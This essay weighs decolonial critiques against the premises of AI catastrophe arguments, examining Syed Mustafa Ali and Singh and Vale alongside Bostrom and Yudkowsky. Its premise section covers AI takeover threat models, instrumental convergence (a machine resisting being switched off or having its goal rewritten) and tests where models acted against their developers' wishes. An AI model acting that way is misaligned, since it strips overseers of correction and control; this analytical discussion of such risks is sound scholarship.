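# Whether decolonial critiques engage the substance of AI catastrophe arguments

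## The catastrophe argument and the decolonial critique, claim by claim

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Several of its best-known writers argue that AI systems far more capable than people might escape human control and kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but with no say over its future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, worked out the core of this view mostly between 2005 and 2008, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky's latest book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, later set out two of its central steps in academic work.

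Decolonial critics argue that European colonial rule left behind ways of ranking people and knowledge that still organise much of the world, including the technology industry. They see the fear of AI catastrophe as belonging to a narrow, mostly Western group whose idea of "humanity" leaves most people out. They add that the peoples Europe colonised have already suffered catastrophe.

Writers in the two literatures share few terms and can easily talk past each other. Reducing each literature to a short list of claims lets readers check which ones a given text addresses.

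### The catastrophe argument in six premises

Versions of the argument differ, but most need something like these steps:

1. People can build AI that is far more capable than any human being.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Very different final goals give an agent similar reasons to seek resources, survival and power (instrumental convergence).
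4. Present training methods do not reliably give AI systems the goals that their developers intend.
5. An AI system with unintended goals could overpower humanity.
6. Preventing this deserves high priority.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares defend the first premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they point to AI companies' declared plans and profit motives, and to the prospect that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. They also note that no known law of physics requires silicon minds to be less capable than biological ones. Aeroplanes and rockets also looked unattainable before people built them. They expect what is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

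Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is the standard statement of orthogonality and instrumental convergence. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, a definition that some decolonial critics reject. He argues that this skill can serve almost any goal, so a brilliant planner could care only about the number of grains of sand on Boracay. Orthogonality is a thesis about what is possible and does not predict which goals a real system will have. Bostrom allows some exceptions: a system with very little intelligence could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also tries to keep the thesis independent of disputes in moral philosophy. Even if there are objective moral truths, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine might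 plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

Instrumental convergence predicts that a machine whose one goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will have a reason to prevent interference and gather material for more hardware, although it values neither for its own sake. It will get further if nobody switches it off or rewrites its goal, and if it has more computers. A modest goal may not remove the problem, because a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on using up resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. However, Bostrom expects the particular actions of such a machine to be hard to foresee, and he admits that where it has rivals of similar strength, the reasons for expansion become complicated in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

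The fourth premise rules out the possibility that developers could simply choose a good goal and install it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, developers do not install goals at all. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from these numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. Their example is evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus doubts the parallel because no engineer paused evolution to run tests and make corrections. Collier observes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that today's models learn from human writing, which carries human values. Tests of recent models, some of which have acted against their developers' wishes, offer more direct evidence than the analogy.

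Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system could defeat humanity, which they compare to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A machine might think thousands of times faster than a person, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human has thought of. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Biology laboratories can tighten their security, cheap AI monitors can watch for signs of plotting, and a would-be conqueror might have to beat billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. Safety researchers also disagree among themselves here. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one system improving itself very suddenly, but according to Collier, most of the field doubts such a leap and expects to learn from weaker systems first. There is still wide agreement that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over, but whether takeover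 would mean extinction is more controversial.

None of these premises has to be certain. Someone who gave each of the first five an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance that all five hold at about 33 percent. A critic can therefore seriously weaken the argument without refuting any premise, by showing that one or two are much less likely than they look. The lower probability might not be reassuring, though. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident but still calls even a small chance of extinction arguably too high.

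That last thought belongs to premise 6, a value judgement that owes much of its force to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. His earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, counts a risk as existential if the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction meets the first half of this definition, and a takeover in which machines kept some people alive, comfortable and powerless for ever would meet the second. A disaster from which humanity could recover meets neither. Bostrom accepts that a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years, is therefore an "endurable" risk, however horrible. He adds in a parenthesis that such disasters could be terminal for persecuted ethnic groups.

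In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made a milder appeal to priority. Its one-sentence statement, which Cybernetic Forests' *We Need To Come Back From The Future* quotes in full, calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not rank AI above these other risks.

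### Coloniality and Wynter's "Man"

Colonialism ordinarily means one country governing another people and taking their land, labour and wealth. Most colonies have since become independent states. Around 1990 the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano introduced the word "coloniality" for the colonial power relations that survived independence. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, take their definition from the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who describes "long-standing patterns of power that emerged as a result of colonialism" and that continue to shape culture, work and knowledge long after colonial rule ends. They find one such pattern in the AI industry, where secure, well-paid jobs cluster in a few Western technology hubs while workers in formerly colonised countries do precarious, badly paid work such as labelling data.

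Quijano distinguished four connected kinds of control: over the economy, over political authority, over gender and sexuality, and over knowledge and people's sense of themselves. Control over knowledge matters most for a dispute about arguments. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, Quijano describes how colonisers taught parts of their culture to some of the people they ruled, to draw them into the institutions of power. European culture became attractive because it gave access to that power, and in time people came to treat this regional culture as if it were universal.

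In *The Darker Side of Western Modernity*, Mignolo (2011) extended this into a thesis about the whole modern age, arguing that there is no modernity without coloniality. For Mignolo, a literary scholar and one of Quijano's closest readers, the scientific revolution and the growth of trade belong to the same history as conquest and slavery, and a historian who tells one without the other leaves out half of that history. He takes an example from Eric Williams, the Trinidadian politician and intellectual. England's revolution of 1688 advanced the principle of free trade, including free trade in human beings. Merchants treated certain lives as expendable, and scholars of the time gave reasons for considering those lives worth less.

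The Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter extended the analysis to the idea of the human. *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003) argues that societies live by some picture of what a proper human being is. In medieval Europe that was the Christian, as opposed to the heretic or the infidel. From the Renaissance onwards, a secular figure that Wynter calls Man replaced the Christian. Man was at first the rational subject of a state, and from the nineteenth century a biological creature with a rank in a racial order. The idea of Man also required an opposite, and Europeans gave that role to the Indigenous peoples of the Americas and to enslaved Africans, whom they portrayed as irrational or less than fully human. The Spanish writer Ginés de Sepúlveda came close to saying that Indigenous Americans differed from Spaniards as monkeys differ from men.

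Wynter calls the outcome "overrepresentation": one type of person, the Western bourgeois, passes for the human as such, and whatever secures that type's well-being appears to secure everybody's. Her critique is compatible with caring about the species, since she sets the interests of Man against those of "the human species itself" and names global warming among the struggles she has in mind.

### The critique in four claims

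Decolonial writing on AI covers much more ground than catastrophe. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure (2024)*, for example, reviews the charge that AI systems pass off Eurocentric knowledge and values as a neutral "view from nowhere", which is a complaint about the systems and could be true whether or not they ever threaten anybody's survival. Where these writers do address the fear of catastrophe, four claims recur:

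1. AI safety writers model the "humanity" they want to protect on a few people.
2. The fear of AI catastrophe reflects the social position of those who voice it.
3. Catastrophe has already happened to colonised peoples.
4. The remedies that safety writers propose would concentrate power.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, make the first claim by applying Wynter to AI safety. They argue that the field's boundaries determine whose injury counts as catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. To test this, they had language models use titles and abstracts to classify 69,290 papers published at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the yearly total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. The method partly explains these low counts. The models assigned each paper to a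 single category, with discrimination defined as ethics and loss of control as safety, so a paper mainly about racial harm was unlikely to count as a safety paper. The figures are better evidence of how rarely safety researchers mention race even in passing. Silva and Oduro also found that most leading AI developers' risk policies set no threshold for discriminatory harm, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

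As an objection to the argument itself, the first claim is stronger against the "potential" half of Bostrom's definition than against the extinction half. Extinction would affect everyone. Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to the whole argument, reports in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* that the feared AI would kill even people in the Amazon rainforest and northern Siberia. But somebody has to decide what humanity's potential is. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, object that Bostrom measures it by "technological maturity", which they take to include the ability to colonise other planets.

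The second claim rests on a general view of knowledge. Mignolo asks of any theory who is speaking and from where. He argues that European thinkers hid their own place, religion, class and sex and spoke in the name of God or Reason, which let a local outlook pass as everyone's. A decolonial critic who brings up the background of AI safety writers is applying this view and may regard doing so as analysis, while a philosopher trained in another tradition would suspect a personal attack. Bostrom concedes a small part of this point. He writes that whether a new technology is an improvement depends on the vantage point, and gives the example of mechanical looms, which made textile production more efficient but threatened handloom weavers' livelihoods.

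The critics' first example for the third claim is the sixteenth century, when Europeans destroyed the Inca and Aztec civilisations and committed genocide on the island that Columbus named Hispaniola. Some also apply the claim to the present, including Singh and Vale, who argue that AI already exposes people in the Global South (roughly, the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries) to dangers "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that safety writers predict. Bostrom's scheme would class the conquest as endurable because it considers the species as a whole, and humanity survived. His critics consider individual peoples, whose world can end even while the species flourishes.

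The fourth claim concerns what to do. Western companies already hold most of the money, data and computing hardware for AI, as Muldoon and Wu point out. Silva and Oduro add that these same developers, together with government institutes and research non-profits, now decide which risks count. Some proposed remedies would need a very strong enforcer. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A critic can accept all six premises and still object to that ban, because the remedy could be bad even if the danger is real.

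Some critics who make these claims make little use of the theory of coloniality. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are allied critics who trace AI safety to a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, and from there to eugenics. Their charges overlap with the first two claims but depend on a particular history of ideas, so a mistake in that history would damage their case but not Quijano's or Wynter's. Silva and Oduro draw on both traditions. Singh and Vale rely less on Quijano than on the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos, for whom "the South" is a metaphor for the suffering that capitalism and colonialism cause. Colonial history is still central enough to their essay to group them with the decolonial critics.

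### Four ways to respond to an argument

A text can discuss the catastrophe argument at length without challenging any of its premises. Whether it challenges them depends largely on which of four things its author is doing.

An author can test a premise by giving a reason to think it true or false. Kraus does this by pointing out that engineers, unlike evolution, can stop and make corrections. An author can also challenge a concept by showing that a key word is vague, shifts in meaning or hides a value judgment. Singh and Vale do this with "existential risk". Bostrom's own categories include a "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly defective form. Singh and Vale propose that this category should include escaping hostile machines by accepting ecological collapse and widespread misery.

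The same essay also disputes priority, saying that the present and near-future risks to the Global South merit greater concern. An author can also explain why people believe the argument. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes the long record of bold predictions about AI partly to the worldviews of those with a stake in the field and partly to opportunism.

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Testing a premise bears on soundness, and so does challenging a concept, because a premise without a clear meaning cannot be true and a word that changes its meaning partway through makes the inference invalid. If "intelligence" meant skill at planning in premise 2 and something much broader in premise 5, the conclusion would no longer follow.

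Disputes about priority are harder to classify because premise 6 is itself about priority. It says only that AI takeover deserves high priority, not that it deserves the highest, so a critic who thinks present harms matter more can accept all six premises. A critic who thinks AI takeover deserves hardly any attention is denying premise 6 and needs to give a reason, as with any other premise.

Explaining why people believe a claim does not by itself address the premises of the argument for it. If everyone who warns of a flood sells sandbags, that is a good reason to check the river, but the height of the water decides whether the warning is right. Dismissing the warning because of the sandbags alone would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin without showing that the origin makes it less likely to be true. Origins do matter when people take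 a claim on trust. Most readers of the Center for AI Safety's statement cannot assess the danger themselves and rely on the signatories' judgement, so evidence that the signatories would have been frightened whether or not the danger was real would give those readers less reason to believe the statement. The same evidence would do little to weaken Bostrom's case for orthogonality, because readers can check that argument step by step.

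The same test applies to safety writers when they answer the four critical claims. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. When an interviewer brought up dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". As a reply to the third claim, this disputes which dangers should take priority, but it doesn't address whether colonised peoples have already lived through a catastrophe or whom "humanity" covers. A safety writer who attributes the whole critique to academic fashion likewise explains why critics believe it without addressing whether they are right.

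## Syed Mustafa Ali: existential risk as a response to a crisis of whiteness

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing scholar at the Open University in Britain, develops the second critical claim, that fear of AI catastrophe reflects the social position of those who voice it, into a historical argument about race. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* (2019), he presents this fear as the latest in a long series of efforts to keep white people at the top of a global hierarchy.

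The article appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, and directly criticizes Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. Geraci applies the term "Apocalyptic AI" to popular science books in which AI and robotics researchers promise that intelligent machines will first create a paradise, and say that people will eventually have to upload their minds into machines to survive. He finds almost the same promises in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions. Ali largely accepts this comparison but objects that Geraci ignores race, which Ali found mentioned only twice in the works he consulted.

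This choice of target limits the article as a reply to the catastrophe argument. The researchers Geraci writes about, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, mostly look forward to superhuman machines, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom warn that such machines could be a disaster. Ali treats this hope and fear as parts of one outlook, so he moves from Geraci's optimists to "existential risk" without discussing orthogonality, instrumental convergence or how developers train AI. He cites Bostrom for an introduction to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

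### From the end of "the world" to the transhuman

Ali begins by redefining "the world" as the global order that grew out of Columbus's voyages from 1492 onwards, with a dominant West at its core and everyone else at its edge. By this definition, a story about the end of the world is about the end of Western dominance, whatever its author intended. Safety writers use the phrase for outcomes such as an AI killing everyone. That would end the colonial order but also kill the people who suffer under it, so Ali needs to link the two meanings.

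Ali offers "White Crisis" as that link. In such a crisis, non-white people increasingly challenge white dominance, and people classed as white become anxious. He takes the idea largely from the geographer Alastair Bonnett, who found that British writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries lamented that the white race was in grave danger during the same period that they asserted its supremacy most boldly. Ali's later examples include Douglas Murray's *The Strange Death of Europe* (2017). He sees Donald Trump's first election and Brexit as one response to the present crisis and transhumanism as another, less obvious one.

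Christian apocalypticism also joins dread to hope, since it holds that the world will soon end in violence but a paradise will follow. The key figure in Ali's history is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages and identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who fought the crusaders, as an Antichrist figure. Columbus held views derived from Joachim's and believed he had a mission to liberate Jerusalem, so crusading prophecy was directly connected to the conquest of the Americas. The connection to AI is much weaker. Ali relies on writers who see a resemblance between Joachim's last age, that of the Holy Spirit, and modern visions of an information age, including the title of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Such a resemblance does not show that prophecy caused anybody's beliefs about AI.

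The last step of Ali's argument draws on Wynter's account of Man. Ali argues that as the people whom Europeans once ranked as less than human win recognition as human, technologists place a new, mostly white transhuman group above a mostly non-white human one. He calls this "algorithmic racism", using the algorithm as a metaphor for a procedure that repeatedly redraws the same hierarchy, first in religious, then scientific, then technological terms.

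This step fits the desire for enhancement better than the fear of AI takeover. Someone who wants to upload their mind may well want to rise above ordinary humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop companies from building superintelligence, and in the future they fear, its white creators die along with everyone else. Ali seems to see that enhancement is the better target, since he suggests that the real threat may come less from AI than from "IA", intelligence augmentation, in which some people gain power over others through smart technology.

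### How far the thesis goes

Ali says that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism and gives it urgency, but denies that it is the only cause. He also describes the whole complex as a strategy for maintaining white dominance, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical". This qualification matters because rhetoric can serve a group's interests and still be accurate. For example, a government might use an epidemic to silence its opponents even though the epidemic is real and needs treating.

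In his conclusion, Ali goes much further and writes that the lens for thinking about whether Apocalyptic AI is possible or plausible is political and "not philosophical, theological, or scientific", although he accepts that these other approaches are entangled with it. This comes close to declaring the six premises irrelevant. Politics does bear on some of them, since whether an AI system could overpower humanity depends partly on who deploys it and who can stop it. But the fourth premise concerns what training does to a neural network, and a history of racial hierarchy cannot settle that.

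Five years later, Ali (2024) went further in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*. Other critics had called AI a tool of white supremacy, but he proposed "thinking about AI as white supremacy". He draws on the German jurist and Nazi party member Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever can suspend the law and saw modern ideas about the state as theological ideas in secular form. This sovereign takes the place God once held. Ali argues that whiteness is trying to occupy this "God-spot" by turning itself into AI, and that on some readings the resulting "god" would take over the surveillance, control and even extermination of human beings. He ends by suggesting that the oppressed might respond with a Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

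Ali still does not discuss misalignment in the later article, but he comes closer to safety writers in one respect. He rejects the view of another critic, Dan McQuillan, that AI is better described as supercharged bureaucracy than as an apocalyptic technology. Both Ali and the safety writers can imagine AI ruling over people and killing them, but they differ about who would be in charge. In Ali's account, a racial order rules through the machine, which seems to require that the machine keep serving that order. According to the fourth premise, no one could rely on the machine to do so, and Ali offers no reason to think that premise false.

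### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Even if Ali is right that racial anxiety and Christian prophecy helped to produce the fear of AI, rejecting the fear for that reason alone would be a genetic fallacy. It would judge the fear by its origins instead of by the arguments for it.

Philosophers who defend "debunking arguments" have a good reply. Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns they have taken it does not thereby learn that Napoleon won, but they lose their reason for confidence until they consult a history book, because the pill would have produced the same belief whatever had happened. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane sets out the general form with two premises: a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and that process does not track the truth. If both are right,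 the belief is unjustified unless the person has other grounds for it.

A debunking argument based on Ali's work would rest on the premises that White Crisis explains why safety writers expect catastrophe, and that it would make them expect catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous. Ali argues for something like the first premise and hardly discusses the second. His own qualification, which allows for other causes, also weakens the first premise, because those causes may include good evidence. Someone who lived through a nuclear accident as a child may fear reactors both because of that memory and because they have studied the safety record.

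The argument might also apply too broadly. Ali lists nuclear war and climate change alongside AI among the events that people with apocalyptic beliefs expect to end civilisation. If a Western history of apocalyptic thinking were enough to discredit the fear of AI, it would also discredit the fear of climate change, which few decolonial critics would accept. Climate scientists can support their concerns with temperature records and physics, so a critic who wants to treat AI differently has to ask what support safety writers have for theirs, which is partly a scientific question.

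*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay posted to an effective altruism forum, tries to draw this distinction. It argues that the philosopher Toby Ord's warnings about AI resemble the prophecies of some evangelicals more than the warnings of climate scientists, because a religious context explains why predictions about AI have kept failing. This is the right sort of evidence, since a long record of error would suggest that something other than the facts was driving the predictions. However, many of those predictions failed because they came too early, and AI has since acquired abilities that forecasters once looked foolish for predicting. The essay also concludes that AI poses "a very real risk to humanity" even without the religious story.

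Standpoint theory offers Ali a different defence. Its proponents hold that people low in a social hierarchy can come to notice things that those above them have little need to notice. A servant, for example, may know far more about an employer's life than the employer knows about the servant's. The philosopher Sandra Harding asks scientists to examine the assumptions everyone in their field shares, because colleagues with similar lives are unlikely to challenge them. The philosopher Alison Wylie adds that a person's social position doesn't automatically give them a better view, and that how much it helps depends on the subject. Standpoint theory therefore gives good grounds for doubting a narrow group's judgement about who would control advanced AI, or whose losses count as catastrophic. There is less reason to expect a person's place in the colonial order to reveal how neural networks behave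 outside their training data.

Each of these defences depends on facts about who believes what. A debunker would have to show that, among people who know equally much about AI and the case for catastrophe, those more anxious about white decline worry more about AI. If the debunker is right, worry about AI should also follow racial conflict more closely than technical progress over time. A defender of standpoint theory would want to know whether people outside the West find the premises less convincing after studying them closely. Ali provides no such comparison, and the surveys below do not measure racial anxiety. They bear mainly on his starting claim that the Apocalyptic AI community is "hegemonically white, male, and Western".

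### Who worries about losing control of AI

Ali's evidence for this claim includes a 2017 *Wired* feature on "Earth's Guardians", whose photograph showed six white Europeans. Newer figures partly support his claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 specialists in AI risk. Of those who gave a region, 43 percent chose North America, 36 percent Europe and 8 percent Asia, and only two people chose Africa. Sixty-eight percent of the specialists were men. However, they work on all kinds of AI risk, and fewer than half listed AI pursuing its own goals as an area of expertise. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* says the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands".

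*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had studied in North America or Europe. If white anxiety were the main cause of the belief, one would expect the opposite. The difference is weak evidence, though, because on a related question about how good or bad advanced AI would be overall, every regional group gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome.

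Familiarity with the arguments may explain concern about catastrophe better than region does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade those who study them, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety. Reading about it can also draw them into the social circles that Ali has in mind, so the finding does not rule out his explanation.

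In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One professor from China said that the country's companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Researchers from Germany and Britain expressed similar doubts, and one contrasted them with the mindset of Silicon Valley. The interviewers call their international comparisons speculative, but the differences between Silicon Valley and both China and Europe suggest that belief in an intelligence explosion reflects a narrow professional culture more than a white or Western one.

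Prominent Asian institutions and researchers have also taken the danger seriously. In Beijing in 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Western colleagues signed a statement calling for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, includes assessing loss-of-control risk among its priorities.

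Surveys of the general public are much larger but use vaguer questions. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) and IT-Online reported the results. For *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), GlobeScan asked members of Generation Z how serious the dangers of AI were.

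| Country | Adults more concerned than excited, 2025 (Pew) | Generation Z calling the dangers "very serious", 2026 (GlobeScan) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| Brazil | about half | 23% |
| India | 19% | 40% |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% |

Italy and India swap places between the two columns. The age groups differ, and attitudes may have changed between the surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) reports that nervousness rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. Neither column divides neatly into white and non-white countries. The questions also don't mention extinction or loss of control, so a respondent might be thinking only of jobs.

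Some polls are more relevant. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* combines surveys from ten countries and puts concern about superintelligence and loss of control at 62 percent, and concern about extinction or other catastrophe at 49 percent. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including seven emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Vietnam. Losing control of advanced AI was among their most common fears, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society and Nigerians the most optimistic, but GZERO Media gives no figures by country for fear of losing control.

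Survey respondents in both China and the West, which are supposedly divided over AI, rank it low among possible causes of human extinction. Students at elite Chinese universities put misaligned AI last, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, and YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that AI came low on the list in Western countries too. China's apparent optimism may also hide some fear. A writer in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* warns that optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside" in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

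African researchers provide a more direct test, because some of them have examined the premises of AI catastrophe arguments. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, call the concern that AI could pursue goals at odds with human values "well-grounded" and discuss what Global South countries could do about it. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, later asked whether Africa might face its own kind of misalignment and concluded that it probably would not. They argue that the same mathematics governs a model wherever people use it, and that African data are one part of a general range of human behaviour. An unfamiliar language or setting may expose a flaw left by training, but they regard the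 flaw itself as "a universal problem".

Ireri and colleagues also object that Western developers built their definition of harm around rich countries, a complaint decolonial critics would recognise. AI companies often define severe economic harm as damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, but Ireri and colleagues point out that a much smaller loss could ruin an African economy. They propose a threshold of 5 percent of a country's GDP instead. So they accept something close to the fourth premise, but they do not endorse the whole catastrophe argument, since their other threshold for severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, far short of extinction.

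*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that countries with advanced AI industries worry about misuse and loss of control, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", meaning the benefits they might forgo. This supports a modest version of Ali's thesis, that a society's position affects which dangers it puts first. It doesn't show that race explains the difference, or that either group has misjudged the danger.

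Ali could reply that African safety researchers' views are not independent evidence. He treats whiteness as a structure as well as a label for people, and Quijano described how colonised elites came to take European culture as universal. Abungu has a master's degree from Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. British and Canadian public bodies supported one co-author's work on the 2026 paper. These ties are a fair reason not to treat the paper as a sample of African opinion. But if African agreement with safety writers is not evidence against Ali's thesis, then the whiteness of most safety writers is little evidence for it. He would then have to show which step in the reasoning relies on a colonial assumption. A natural place to start would be the claim by Ireri and colleagues that all human behaviour falls within one universal range.

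## Singh and Vale: existential risk in the Global South

While Ali looks for the origins of the fear of AI catastrophe, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale ask which catastrophes that fear leaves out. They were doctoral students in Edinburgh and Leiden when they wrote their essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry. The essay was part of a series for which the institute invited less familiar perspectives on common AI terms. Singh and Vale keep the term "existential risk" and argue that it already fits what AI is doing to people in the Global South.

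Singh and Vale borrow from disaster research the idea that damage depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the hazard itself. An earthquake that cracks walls in one city may flatten another. By this reasoning, AI far short of superintelligence could devastate a society that colonial rule left with weak institutions and little social insurance. They complain that popular accounts favour "one-hit knock-outs" such as asteroids and neglect harms that build up or combine.

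Singh and Vale argue that northern countries develop autonomous weapons and use them mainly against people in the South. A United Nations panel reported that weapons with a "fire, forget and find" capability, which can attack without a link to an operator, had struck retreating forces and supply convoys in Libya. However, several of Singh and Vale's sources on civilian deaths concern drones that human pilots usually flew remotely, so they are better evidence of harm from northern military technology than from AI.

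The economic case is that chatbots may now take over call-centre work that companies in rich countries outsourced to places such as the Philippines. Singh and Vale cite a press report that companies used bots less than 10 percent of the time before the Covid pandemic and might reach 35 percent by the end of 2021. Singh and Vale expect many workers to lose their income and, with it, their means of survival. The figures measure how often companies used bots, so they do not establish how many jobs were lost.

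The environmental case covers the minerals that AI hardware needs and the electronic waste it becomes. Poorer countries supply many of the resources and receive much of the waste, and their environmental agencies often lack the money to limit the damage. Singh and Vale think the damage could drive people from their homes.

None of the three cases includes an estimate of how many people might die or whether the society could recover. This makes it hard to assess the claim that these dangers are as large as those safety writers predict.

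### "Technological maturity" and "flawed realisation"

Bostrom measures humanity's potential by "technological maturity", which Singh and Vale take to include colonising other planets. They therefore conclude that the harm he fears is "simply the lost ability to continually accumulate capital" in ways that exhaust people and ecosystems. Their argument is partly persuasive. By Bostrom's measure, humanity would have failed even if it lived well for a million years without wanting such technology, and people who do not share his ambitions have no obvious reason to agree.

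The word "simply" overstates the point, because extinction would also kill everyone alive. Writers who worry about AI can also drop the idea of technological maturity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) follows Toby Ord in speaking of humanity's "potential to thrive", which need not involve other planets. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The objection is a good reason to change how Bostrom measures loss, but it does not make an AI takeover less likely.

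Singh and Vale also use Bostrom's category of "flawed realisation" against him. They apply it to a future in which humanity escapes hostile superintelligence but ecosystems are left in collapse and vulnerable populations in misery. They would apply it even to a friendly superintelligence if achieving it involved the same harms.

Bostrom would find this argument hard to dismiss, because it uses his own standard. But the category covers only outcomes that are "dismally and irremediably flawed". If later generations could end the misery, it would be terrible but not irremediable, and Singh and Vale do not explain why it would be permanent. They could have argued that a small group controlling superintelligent machines might be able to keep an unjust order in place for ever. A safety programme aimed only at making machines obedient would do nothing to prevent this.

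In this argument, Singh and Vale do not dispute any of the five premises about AI. They do object to presenting progress towards superintelligence as if it were outside human control, when in their view the pursuit of profit drives it. Yudkowsky and Soares would largely agree, since they cite the same profit motive as a reason to expect superintelligence.

### Whether a single population can face an existential risk

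Leaders of small island states have long called climate change an existential threat to their countries, and nobody takes them to mean human extinction. So "existential" can have a clear meaning when applied to a single population. By analogy with Bostrom's definition, a risk is existential for a people if it could destroy them or permanently and drastically curtail their future. This use is compatible with Bostrom's view, since he accepts that a disaster humanity survives may be terminal for a persecuted group.

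This analogy changes whose survival is at stake but keeps the requirement of permanence. Without that requirement, any grave harm to a poor country would be existential, and "existential" would mean no more than "grave". Few of the cases that Singh and Vale describe meet the requirement. Drone strikes have killed many civilians, but Singh and Vale do not show that they endanger the survival of a whole people. A country that loses its call centres may find other work. Ecological collapse comes closest, because it could make a homeland uninhabitable.

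The categories that risk researchers use for smaller disasters also have a gap. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, lists some proposed thresholds for a "global catastrophe": 10 million deaths, 10 trillion dollars of damage, or a tenth of the world's population. A disaster that wiped out a nation of 100,000 people, along with its language and laws, could fall short of all three. These thresholds measure harm to individuals and financial damage, but not the further loss of a people.

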